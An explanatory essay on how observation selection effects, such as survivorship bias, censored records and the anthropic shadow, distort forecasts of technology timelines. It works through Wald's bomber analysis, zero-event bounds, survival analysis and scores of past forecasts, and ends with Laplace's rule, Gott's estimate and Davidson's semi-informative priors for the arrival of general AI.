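# Observation selection effects in inferring technology timelines from the historical record

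## What is an observation selection effect, and when does it spoil an inference?

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises when how evidence reaches an observer depends on what the observer wants to estimate. For example, a pollster who phones homes at midday to find out how many people have jobs will get too low a figure, because many people with jobs are out.

Forecasters use history to estimate when a decisive development will arrive and how dangerous it will be. A decisive development is a technology whose first possession or use would settle a contest between rivals or change the course of history. The one that now draws the most attention is general AI, an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Forecasters look at how long earlier inventions took, how earlier arms races ended, and how many years have gone by without a disaster.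 But this record is incomplete, because abandoned projects tend to drop out of it, unfinished ones have no completion date, and some disasters would have left nobody to record them.

### Wald's bombers

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald was a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that answered questions from the American military. Around 1943 he wrote eight memoranda on how to judge a bomber's weak points from the damage on the bombers that came back. The Center for Naval Analyses later published them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980).

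In the popular version, officers wanted to put armour where the returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to put it where there were none. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little documentary support for this story, though he quotes a recollection by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits. Casselman also holds that Wald never said what the military should do. That is slightly too strong, because Wald remarks in the last memorandum that its results can guide where to place armour.

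The reasoning itself is on firm ground. In one of Wald's examples, with invented figures, 400 planes fly a mission and 359 return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and suppose that earlier hits do not weaken it. A plane then survives j hits with probability q^j. If a fraction a_j of all the planes came home with j hits, the fraction that received j hits, lost planes included, must be a_j/q^j. Assume too that only enemy fire brings planes down. Then these fractions add up to the share of planes that the enemy hit at all:

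a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ = 1 − a₀

Here that gives 0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.4, and q comes out at 0.85.

The engines make up 26.9% of the plane's exposed area, so they should take about the same share of the hits, but they carry only 19.3% of the holes on the returning planes. The chance of surviving an engine hit is therefore 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61, so an engine hit brings the plane down 39% of the time. The fuselage carries 38.6% of the holes, more than any other part, but a hit there brings the plane down only 5% of the time. Armouring the fuselage because of its holes would be survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that survived a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it.

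Wald could correct the bias because he knew two things from outside the sample, how many planes set out and where bullets tend to land. He showed that the survivors' damage could not reveal where bullets tend to land. If every hole on the returning planes is in one area, the enemy may never hit the rest of the plane, or every hit there may be fatal, and the survivors would look the same in both cases. His remedy was to take the pattern of hits from the known dispersion of the guns, or to fire dummy bullets at a plane and record where they struck. Historians of technology seldom have comparable evidence from outside the surviving record.

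### Three filters

The bombers are an example of a selected record, in which only some of the cases reach the person studying them. Similarly, a firm that gives up on an invention may never publish what it tried. But the missing cases did exist, and a patient researcher can sometimes recover a few of them, or at least find out how many there were.

By contrast, a case is censored when its outcome has not yet occurred at the time someone reads the record, so the reader knows only a minimum duration. Suppose an engineer tests a hundred lamps for 1,000 hours and thirty are still burning at the end. Nobody has hidden anything about those thirty, but lamps will look shorter-lived than they are if the engineer leaves them out or records them as failures at 1,000 hours. A technology that people have pursued for decades without success is censored in the same way.

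Observer selection filters out past histories that would have left no observers. For example, no geologist's data could include an asteroid impact that wiped out all life on Earth, because no one would have been left to collect the data. Philosophers call the set of these histories the anthropic shadow, and they disagree about whether it biases estimates of risk at all.

### How did this case come to be in front of me?

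One needs three terms from probability theory to tell when a filter spoils an inference. The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability that the person gives the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Bayes's theorem connects the three, and it is easiest to use with odds. The posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, so evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses leaves the odds unchanged.

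A filter affects an inference by changing the likelihood of the evidence. The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, illustrates this with two pairs of cases. In one pair, David studies ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. If he went looking for centenarians, their survival is almost no evidence about the diet, since he would have found ten of them anyway. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young, and all of them had then reached 100, he would have strong evidence that the diet is beneficial.

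Suppose the diet, if it works, doubles each person's chance of reaching 100, and David initially gives that hypothesis a 10% probability. If ten people chosen in youth all reach 100, that outcome is 2^10, or 1,024, times more likely if the diet works, and his posterior rises above 99%. If he instead sought out the ten because of their age, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and his probability stays at about 10%. The people and their medical histories could be the same in both cases.

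In the other pair of cases, Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little or nothing about small fish. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so Thomas concludes that the impossibility of seeing anything else does not by itself make evidence worthless. He adds that the first verdict holds only if Sarah knows the size of the holes. If she didn't, catching only large fish would give her some evidence that the pond had no small ones.

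So the test for any record is whether the process that brought it to the analyst was more likely under one hypothesis than under another. If a fire destroys half of an archive at random, the surviving half gives a less precise estimate but not a biased one. A filter that depends on the quantity being estimated spoils the inference if the analyst ignores it. An analyst who knows how the filter works, as Wald did, can include it in the likelihood and may still get a usable estimate. The inference cannot be rescued when the filter matters and nobody knows how strong it is.

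### Counting events that have not happened

Much of the evidence about dangerous technologies is a record of years in which nothing happened. If the yearly rate of some event is r, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with a quiet record, r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for small medical trials. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, r is close to 3/n when n is large, a shortcut doctors know as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero to use the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

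Fifty quiet years thus give a 95% upper bound of about 6% a year (5.8% by the exact formula). This bound is loose. A yearly rate of 1% produces fifty quiet years 61% of the time and a rate of 0.1% produces them 95% of the time, so the record is only 1.6 times as likely under the lower rate. Larger samples can also leave wide uncertainty. In a medical example from *The First Positive* (2022), no false positives in 13,000 cases put the false-positive rate between zero and 3/13,000. The chance that a positive result is correct could then be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%.

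The bound is also not a best guess, because it uses only the likelihood, and a posterior needs a prior as well. Several priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different answers when the count is zero. After fifty years without an event, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable gives an expected rate of 1 in 52, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 102. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends that analysts put what they know into the prior and work with the whole posterior, because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when it is used in a further calculation. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds.

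The n in the formula stands for exposure, the amount of time or use during which the event could have happened and been counted. Calendar years are often a poor measure of it. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three with miles in place of years. Waymo's taxis drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to company figures cited by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers. Counting calendar years would give 2020 and 2024 equal weight, although the mileage in 2024 was about 280 times higher.

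The second half of the definition, that someone would have counted the event, matters just as much. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a claim of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglary with one where only 10% have reported at all. The count is zero in both cities, but only in the first does it give much reason to think burglary is rare.

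Past exposure can also become less relevant. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, notes that if anything changes, we can't be certain that all of a car's accident-free miles are still relevant. A new version of the software or a new city makes some of the old miles count for less, and no formula determines how much less.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

Unlike the bomber example, observer selection raises the question of whether one's own existence is evidence. Philosophers have two main rules for handling this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were drawn at random from the observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if they were true.

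An example with the population sizes that Thomas uses shows how SSA and SIA differ. A fair coin decides whether the world will contain 10 people or 100, and each person gets a number, starting from 1. Before seeing her number, one of them considers how large her world is. Under SSA the odds are even, because she was certain to exist either way. Under SIA they are 10 to 1 for the large world. She then learns that she is number 7. The chance of that was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so under either rule the odds of the small world increase by a factor of 10. She is now 91% confident that the world is small under SSA, and 50% confident under SIA.

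SSA also needs a reference class, the set of observers the reasoner counts herself among. If 90 of the 100 inhabitants of the large world were dogs, and the reference class excluded dogs, she would learn nothing from her number about which world she was in. Forecasters face a more familiar form of this problem when they decide which past inventions a new one resembles.

Neither rule has won general agreement, and *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* acknowledges that both have consequences most people find hard to accept. It also shows that the choice between them often makes no difference, because their conclusions differ only if the hypotheses that remain plausible after considering all the evidence imply different numbers of observers. Thomas would keep ordinary reasoning about chance out of the dispute. On this view, someone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a probability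 of one half, however many people the toss will create. This leaves open what someone should believe when they don't know who they are, but that limitation seems acceptable.

### Arrival and danger

Forecasts about a dangerous technology involve two rates that people easily confuse. The arrival rate is the chance per year that a technology that does not yet exist will arrive, and the other is the rate of catastrophe once it exists. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* separates the corresponding questions in a model of the Cold War. The first is whether such a conflict happens at all, and the second is whether it would carry a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction if it did. In a world that never had a cold war, the risk could be either, and that world's peaceful history would not show which.

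Different combinations of the two rates can also produce the same total risk. A 50% chance that a technology arrives this decade, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, gives a total risk of 5%. So does a 10% chance of arrival with a 50% chance of catastrophe. Someone who has estimated only the total can't tell how soon the technology is likely to arrive or how dangerous its arrival would be.

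Estimates of a technology's arrival rate and of its danger also draw on different stretches of the record. Years in which people tried and failed to build it count as exposure for the arrival rate, but not for the danger. If engineers pursued a technology for 45 years and it has now existed for five without a catastrophe, the correct n for bounding the yearly rate of catastrophe is 5. The approximation 3/n is too crude for so small an n, and the exact bound is 45%. Using n = 50 would wrongly put the bound at about 6%.

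## Do histories of past technologies show how long the next one will take?

Histories of past technologies can show how long the next one will take, but only if they include the attempts that failed or have not finished. Most histories leave these out because their compilers start from technologies that exist, look up when serious work on each one began, and count the years until it arrived.

Histories of completed technologies omit abandoned projects, including several nuclear weapons programmes that governments have kept secret. They also omit projects that are still running. Physicists have pursued controlled fusion power since around 1950, for example, and no fusion plant supplies a grid yet.

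How long fusion took also depends on how the goal is defined. The first hydrogen bomb released a large amount of fusion energy in 1952. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of the fuel than its lasers delivered to it. Nobody has yet sold electricity from fusion. Someone compiling a list of past technologies who chooses the goal after seeing these results can record a wait of a couple of years or more than seventy, or leave fusion off the list.

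Even after a technology arrives, it may not last. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 but stopped flying in 2003, mostly because of its noise and high operating costs, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025). Most lists of breakthroughs would still count it as a success. The starting date is just as open to choice. George Cayley drew a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and the Wright brothers began their work in 1899, so powered flight in 1903 took 104 years if counted from Cayley's drawing, or four if counted from the start of the Wrights' work.

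### A hundred projects

A history that covers only successful projects can greatly underestimate how long technologies take. If a hundred teams each pursue a different technology with a constant arrival rate of 2% a year, the average wait is 1/0.02, or 50 years. After 30 years, e^(−0.02 × 30), or 55%, of the projects would still be unfinished, and about 45 would have succeeded. Those 45 would have taken 13.5 years on average, so a history based on them alone would put the average wait at just over a quarter of the true figure.

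The 13.5-year average depends mostly on when the historian looked. If the arrival rate were 1% a year, making the true average wait 100 years, about 26 projects would succeed within the 30 years, after an average of 14.3 years. If the rate were 0.1%, making the true average wait 1,000 years, about three would succeed, after an average of 14.9 years. The average stays a little under 15 years because a project that needs more than 30 years can't be among the successes. The proportion of projects that succeed does change, but nobody can work it out from a list of successes.

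The historian can recover the right answer by counting the years of work on every project. Before rounding, the successful projects account for about 610 project-years and the unfinished ones for about 1,646. Dividing the 45 successes by the total of 2,256 gives a success rate of 2% a year. The historian needs to know only how long the unfinished projects have gone on so far, not how they will end.

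### How survival analysis uses unfinished cases

Dividing successes by project-years assumes that the arrival rate is constant. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use to study patient survival, does not need that assumption. For each age at which a project succeeded, the analyst takes the projects still under way just before that age and calculates the share that remained unfinished after it. Multiplying the shares up to a given age estimates the fraction of projects that remain unfinished at that age. An unfinished project stays in the count until the age at which it was last observed, then leaves without counting as a success.

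For example, suppose that one of five projects succeeds after 5 years, backers drop another after 8, a third succeeds after 12, and the last two are still running after 20. At year 5, four of the five projects continue, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still unfinished is 80%. At year 12, two of the three remaining projects continue, so the estimate falls to two-thirds of 80%, or 53%. It is still above 50% when the record ends, so it doesn't give a median wait. Someone who looked only at the two successes would think that such projects always finish within 12 years.

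The method works only if the projects that leave the record had the same prospects as those that stay. That assumption is reasonable for projects that are unfinished only because they started recently, but much less so for abandoned ones, since teams tend to give up when the work is going badly.

Suppose that 50 of the hundred projects have an arrival rate of 4% and the other 50 are impossible, though nobody knows this at the start. About 35 projects succeed within 30 years. If the teams on the impossible projects all quit after 10 years, and the historian treats those projects as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is that 62% of projects succeed within 30 years. Keeping the abandoned projects in the count for the full 30 years gives the correct figure of 35%, but the historian can do this only if someone recorded that those projects existed.

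### Davidson's milestones

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, lists 11 ambitious scientific and technical efforts that succeeded. Their median completion time was 75 years. In a reply to a reader under Open Philanthropy's forum post about the report, Davidson wrote that even some of the best examples of quick and dramatic progress took over 50 years on average to reach a milestone. He also acknowledged that the list omits many failed projects.

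This omission makes the waits look too short and success look too likely. Including failed projects could only lower the estimated arrival rate, because each would add years of work without adding a success. Choosing quick examples also makes the estimated rate too high. So if the dates are sound, an average of over 50 years is closer to a minimum than to a typical wait for projects of this kind.

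A list of goals also leaves out inventions that nobody was seeking. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, came across X-rays in 1895 while studying something else. Their absence makes important technologies look rarer than they are, but it doesn't affect estimates of how long people wait for something they are trying to build.

Davidson tries to correct for the missing failures before using the record in his forecasting model. On his optimistic reading, a serious research field has a 50% chance of reaching such a goal within 50 years. On his conservative reading, which allows for selection, the chance is 25% within 100 years. The size of that allowance is a judgement. He says that his arguments from history are fairly weak and that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

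Mathematics offers a cleaner record, because mathematicians keep track of unsolved conjectures. Davidson cites the research group AI Impacts, which investigated notable conjectures that it had not explicitly selected for difficulty and estimated that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. At that rate, half of all conjectures would still be open after about 118 years. Davidson considers these the best data he has, but the least informative about general AI, because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like building general AI.

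His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including very old ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only the last has happened. The historical record therefore looks much less encouraging when cases are chosen from what people once wanted rather than what they eventually got.

### The doubters people remember

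People who expect a technology soon often point to experts who were badly wrong. In October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Six years later Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at ten per cent, according to his colleague Leo Szilard. Fermi's team produced one in Chicago in December 1942.

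Stories of experts dismissing a technology become well known when the experts turn out to be wrong. If experts dismissed a hundred ideas and five worked, later writers would tell those five stories and probably forget the other ninety-five ideas. They could tell the same five stories if ninety-five of the ideas had worked, so the stories can't show how often expert doubt is mistaken.

Doubters who were right are harder to find, but there are many. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Anyone who doubted that this would lead to power stations by 1975 was right. In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a fusion researcher at MIT, warned that even if the fusion programme produced a reactor, no one would want it, and more than forty years later no power company runs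 a fusion reactor.

Old forecasts contain more examples. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, including human hibernation for months or years, excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of experts later put these among the worst forecasts on the list.

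*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives a military example. The novelist Ralph Peters had imagined an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship in a book set in 2020. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon forecast that no such guns would be available on ground vehicles or aircraft by that year. As far as the public knows, O'Hanlon was right, but people don't tell this story when they talk about the future of technology.

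Doubters are also at a disadvantage because their forecasts can be proved wrong sooner than they can be proved right. The Wrights refuted their doubters one morning in 1903, but a forecast that a technology is at least fifty years away can't be confirmed until the fifty years are over. Until then, both the forecast and the project it concerns are censored, meaning that their outcomes aren't yet known.

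Still, the anecdotes support the weaker conclusion that an expert's "not for fifty years" doesn't rule out arrival in two. Wilbur Wright knew as much about flight as anyone, yet two years before success his forecast was off by almost half a century. Finding out how often this happens requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### Scoring old forecasts

Several researchers have scored such sets of forecasts and found hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from how they chose the forecasts and what they counted as a hit.

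Albright, in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), scored all hundred of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, so he could not pick out the good or bad ones. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of all the forecasts were accurate, compared with about 80% of those about computers and communication.

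Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker than 90 to 95% of the innovations arriving by 2000, and concludes that they probably did not and were hugely overconfident. This is good evidence against two very prominent forecasters, but their list contains only things they expected to happen, so scoring it can reveal only excessive optimism. The stories about Rutherford and the Wrights can reveal only excessive doubt.

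A smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which Kott and Perconti summarise, covered both kinds of error. Forecasters had expected nine of 18 mental health care scenarios from 1981 to happen within 30 years, and the other nine not to. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least as well about 5% of the time, so the result is probably not luck, though 18 scenarios in one field are a small sample.

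The largest collection of forecasts comes from Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, who worked for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they first studied 310 forecasts, then extracted 2,279 from 300 documents from academia, industry, government and other public sources. They judged 2,092 of these specific and complete enough to assess, and could verify 1,055 against later evidence.

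More than half of the extracted forecasts thus have no verdict. Failed forecasts may be harder to verify, because a technology that arrives tends to leave products and press coverage, while one that doesn't may leave very little. If so, the hit rate among the verified forecasts would overstate the rate for all the forecasts.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate about timing, whereas expert judgement produced the most forecasts whose events had happened. By their count, about 38 or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those further ahead.

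Fye and colleagues also observed that forecasters were as likely to overestimate a wait as to underestimate it. Unfinished cases matter here too, so these errors may not cancel out. When a predicted event is overdue, the forecast has underestimated the wait by an unknown amount, but a tally of events with known dates would leave that forecast out.

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result for military technology. They searched for works from the 1990s that forecast warfare in 2020 and kept five, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and Peters's novel. They excluded works with a vague time horizon or few technical details. From the remaining works they dropped statements that were vague, that they could not judge from open sources, or that concerned nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or purely naval or air operations, which left 81 statements. They also removed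 caveats, so a forecast that a technology might be available if research went well became a forecast that it would be available.

Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements. At least four scored each one, and they could give partial credit. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, some technologically advanced country had a tested system, a product on sale or a system in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, cyber operations and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

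Different rules for counting a forecast as successful explain a good part of the gap between 76% and 14%. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that a technology would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2002. Kott and Perconti would count this as a complete success because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they required the event to fall within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year, which here means roughly 2013 to 2027. The average of 0.76 is therefore encouraging evidence that people can foresee which technologies will exist, but weak evidence about whether they can predict when those technologies will appear.

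Some of the 81 statements were also easy. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, but the V-22 Osprey, a military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989, before any of the five sources appeared. Most of the experts gave that statement half marks. Pooling several sources lowered the average for weapons that fire at visible targets, which was the lowest of any group at 0.50. Four of the nine statements in that group form two contradictory pairs, one about lasers and one about electromagnetic guns, so at most one statement in each pair could be entirely true.

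Kott and Perconti regard another limitation as far more serious. They scored only the technologies that forecasters predicted and left out those that arrived without anyone predicting them. A forecaster who made three safe predictions and missed a decisive development would get a perfect score.

### Why the scores settle so little

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies for Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much of value from them. He noticed that most arguments rest on anecdotes, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing famous failures. The systematic studies improve on this, but many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One example is a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet would meet that description in different decades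 depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even clear forecasts usually lack a stated degree of confidence and a baseline, and a fair score needs both. A forecaster who is right half the time has a good record if they were 50% sure of each forecast, but a poor one if they were 90% sure. The baseline could be what educated people would have guessed at the time or what a simple extrapolation would have given. Without one, a high hit rate may just mean that the questions were easy. The Tauri Group compared its forecasts with random guesses, and six of the eight forecasting methods did better than the guesses, but Muehlhauser does not find such comparisons convincing.

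He also commissioned a follow-up from Mullins, completed in 2018, that focused on long-range forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when an event would first occur. That suits a forecast about an invention, but not one about the size of a population in 2000. The notes to the review published by Open Philanthropy say that this led to counterintuitive verdicts in many cases and advise against drawing major conclusions from the study.

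A more recent assessment, listed in the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*, is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, which is mildly favourable, judging by its title. The best-designed long-range questions come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for checkable forecasts about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. Muehlhauser points out that people have nevertheless cited them as evidence that experts do little better than chance beyond five years. Tetlock and colleagues published further results on the longer forecasts in 2023, but these concern world politics rather than the arrival of inventions.

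## Does the failure to build general AI so far count for a later date?

The failure to build general AI so far does count for a later date, but only slightly for anyone who never expected it to come quickly. Researchers founded artificial intelligence as a field at a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. Building a generally intelligent machine has been one of the field's central aims ever since, but after seventy years nobody has built one. Sceptics often argue that something people have failed to do for seventy years probably won't happen in the next ten.

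The years of failure are evidence for a later date, because people were trying to build general AI and would have noticed a success, at least if it had left anyone alive. How far the failures should move an estimate depends on the initial estimate.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for a run of failures. Suppose that each year of research has the same chance p of producing general AI, and that nobody knows p. Laplace would treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally probable at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and averaging this over all values of p gives

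∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the next m years all fail given that n years already have. The chance of a success somewhere in those m years is therefore

m/(n + m + 1)

For a single year this is 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that it is as if the forecaster had seen one "virtual" success and one "virtual" failure before starting to count.

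With 70 yearly failures from 1956 to 2026, the rule gives general AI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in the next year and a 10 in 81 chance, about 12%, in the next ten. Davidson applied the same rule to the 64 failures up to 2020 and got a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

### Gott's estimate

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula in 1993 without using trials. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. In that case, the Wall would last for another third of its age to three times its age, or about 2.7 to 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

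By the same reasoning, the chance that something which has lasted T years will end within another t years is t/(T + t). For the absence of general AI, with T = 70 and t = 10, the chance is 10/80, or 12.5%.

This agreement does not give Laplace's figure independent support, because Laplace's rule converges to Gott's estimate as the trials get shorter. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the rule gives 120/961, which rounds to 12.5%.

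Gott's reasoning also requires that the moment of asking be ordinary. People are more likely to ask when general AI will arrive if the field is moving quickly, so the timing of the question is subject to a selection effect. If interest peaks shortly before success, 12.5% is too low. But interest also peaked in the 1960s and the early 1980s, so a peak is weak evidence that success is near.

### Why Laplace's starting point is too optimistic

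Someone using Laplace's rule at Dartmouth, with each year as a trial, would have given general AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The choice of a year is arbitrary, and the ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. After seventy years the length of a trial hardly matters, but Davidson points out that a forecaster whose initial probability is much too high will still be too optimistic after counting the failures.

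He compares this to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for another month, without considering what everyone knows about buildings. Similarly, people knew before 1956 that ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year.

Davidson published his alternative in March 2021. He replaced Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that a forecaster has to choose:

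- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first trial;
- the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate;
- the date from which to count failures;
- the definition of a trial, which could be a year or some amount of research effort.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and the number of virtual successes is v, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

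1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. For yearly trials, Davidson's central choice is an N of 300, also with one virtual success. Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next m years is m/(N − 1 + n + m), which gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next decade.

The table uses this formula to compare the chance of success within ten years before any failures and after seventy.

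| First-trial probability | Next ten years, as seen in 1956 | Next ten years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

A long run of failures barely changes an estimate that was already low. Someone who started at 1/300 gave seventy straight failures an 81% chance, so the failures should hardly surprise them, whereas someone who started with Laplace's rule gave them a chance of 1 in 71.

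The failures count heavily against people who expected quick success. Davidson imagines a forecaster who in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 has fallen from a third to about 7%, while the weight on 1/1000 has risen to 56%. But very low forecasts for the coming decade come almost entirely from having initially thought the task extremely hard.

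### Choosing the inputs

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson found it the hardest to estimate. He based it partly on the list of successful milestones, which omits failures, and partly on two rough upper limits. For the first, he applied the same method to other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. The method would be too generous if it predicted that many of them would arrive within ten years, so he set a limit of 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter reading. For the second, he assumed that history contains two developments as transformative as general AI would be, which puts the yearly chance of general AI below about 1/130. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

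The number of virtual successes should reflect how sure the forecaster is about the difficulty. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years of work fail. The yearly chance then falls to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with 0.1. Using 0.1 would suit someone who thinks general AI must be either very easy or very hard, because fifty years of failure would rule out "very easy". Davidson prefers a number between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 in his central case would lower the probability for the next decade from 2.6% to 2.2%.

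The starting date makes only a modest difference if early years count for less than modern ones. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036 is 4.2% when counting from 1956, and it barely changes when counting from 1945, around the time of the first digital computers. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, would cut it to 0.22%, but this treats a year of Neolithic farming as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%.

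### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are also a poor measure of exposure in the history of AI, because far more people work on it now than in 1957. If the number of researchers grows by 11% a year, half of all AI research was done in the last seven years, and the next ten years will produce about 1.8 times as much research as all the years before them. If each year of one researcher's work counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 65% chance of success in the next decade. Davidson tried this definition and got 71% by 2036.

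He rejects it because it ignores that research tends to yield less as a field grows. It would also leave a forecaster as hopeful as ever after a thousand years of failure if the number of researchers kept growing. He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far. A field that grows at a steady rate then gets the same number of trials every year, and a field that grows faster gets more.

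American research grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson put the growth of AI research at about 11%. On this measure, each year of AI research counts for about two and a half ordinary years. This adds past failures as well as future chances, but the estimate rises because the failures do little to reduce a low starting probability. His central figure for 2036 goes from 4% to 8%. The same method gives about 5% for the ten years from 2026, instead of 2.6%.

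Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the most computing power, or compute, used to develop a single system as one trial. The result depends heavily on where the count begins. Starting from the amount a dollar bought in 1956, compute had grown by almost eighteen orders of magnitude by 2020 without producing general AI.

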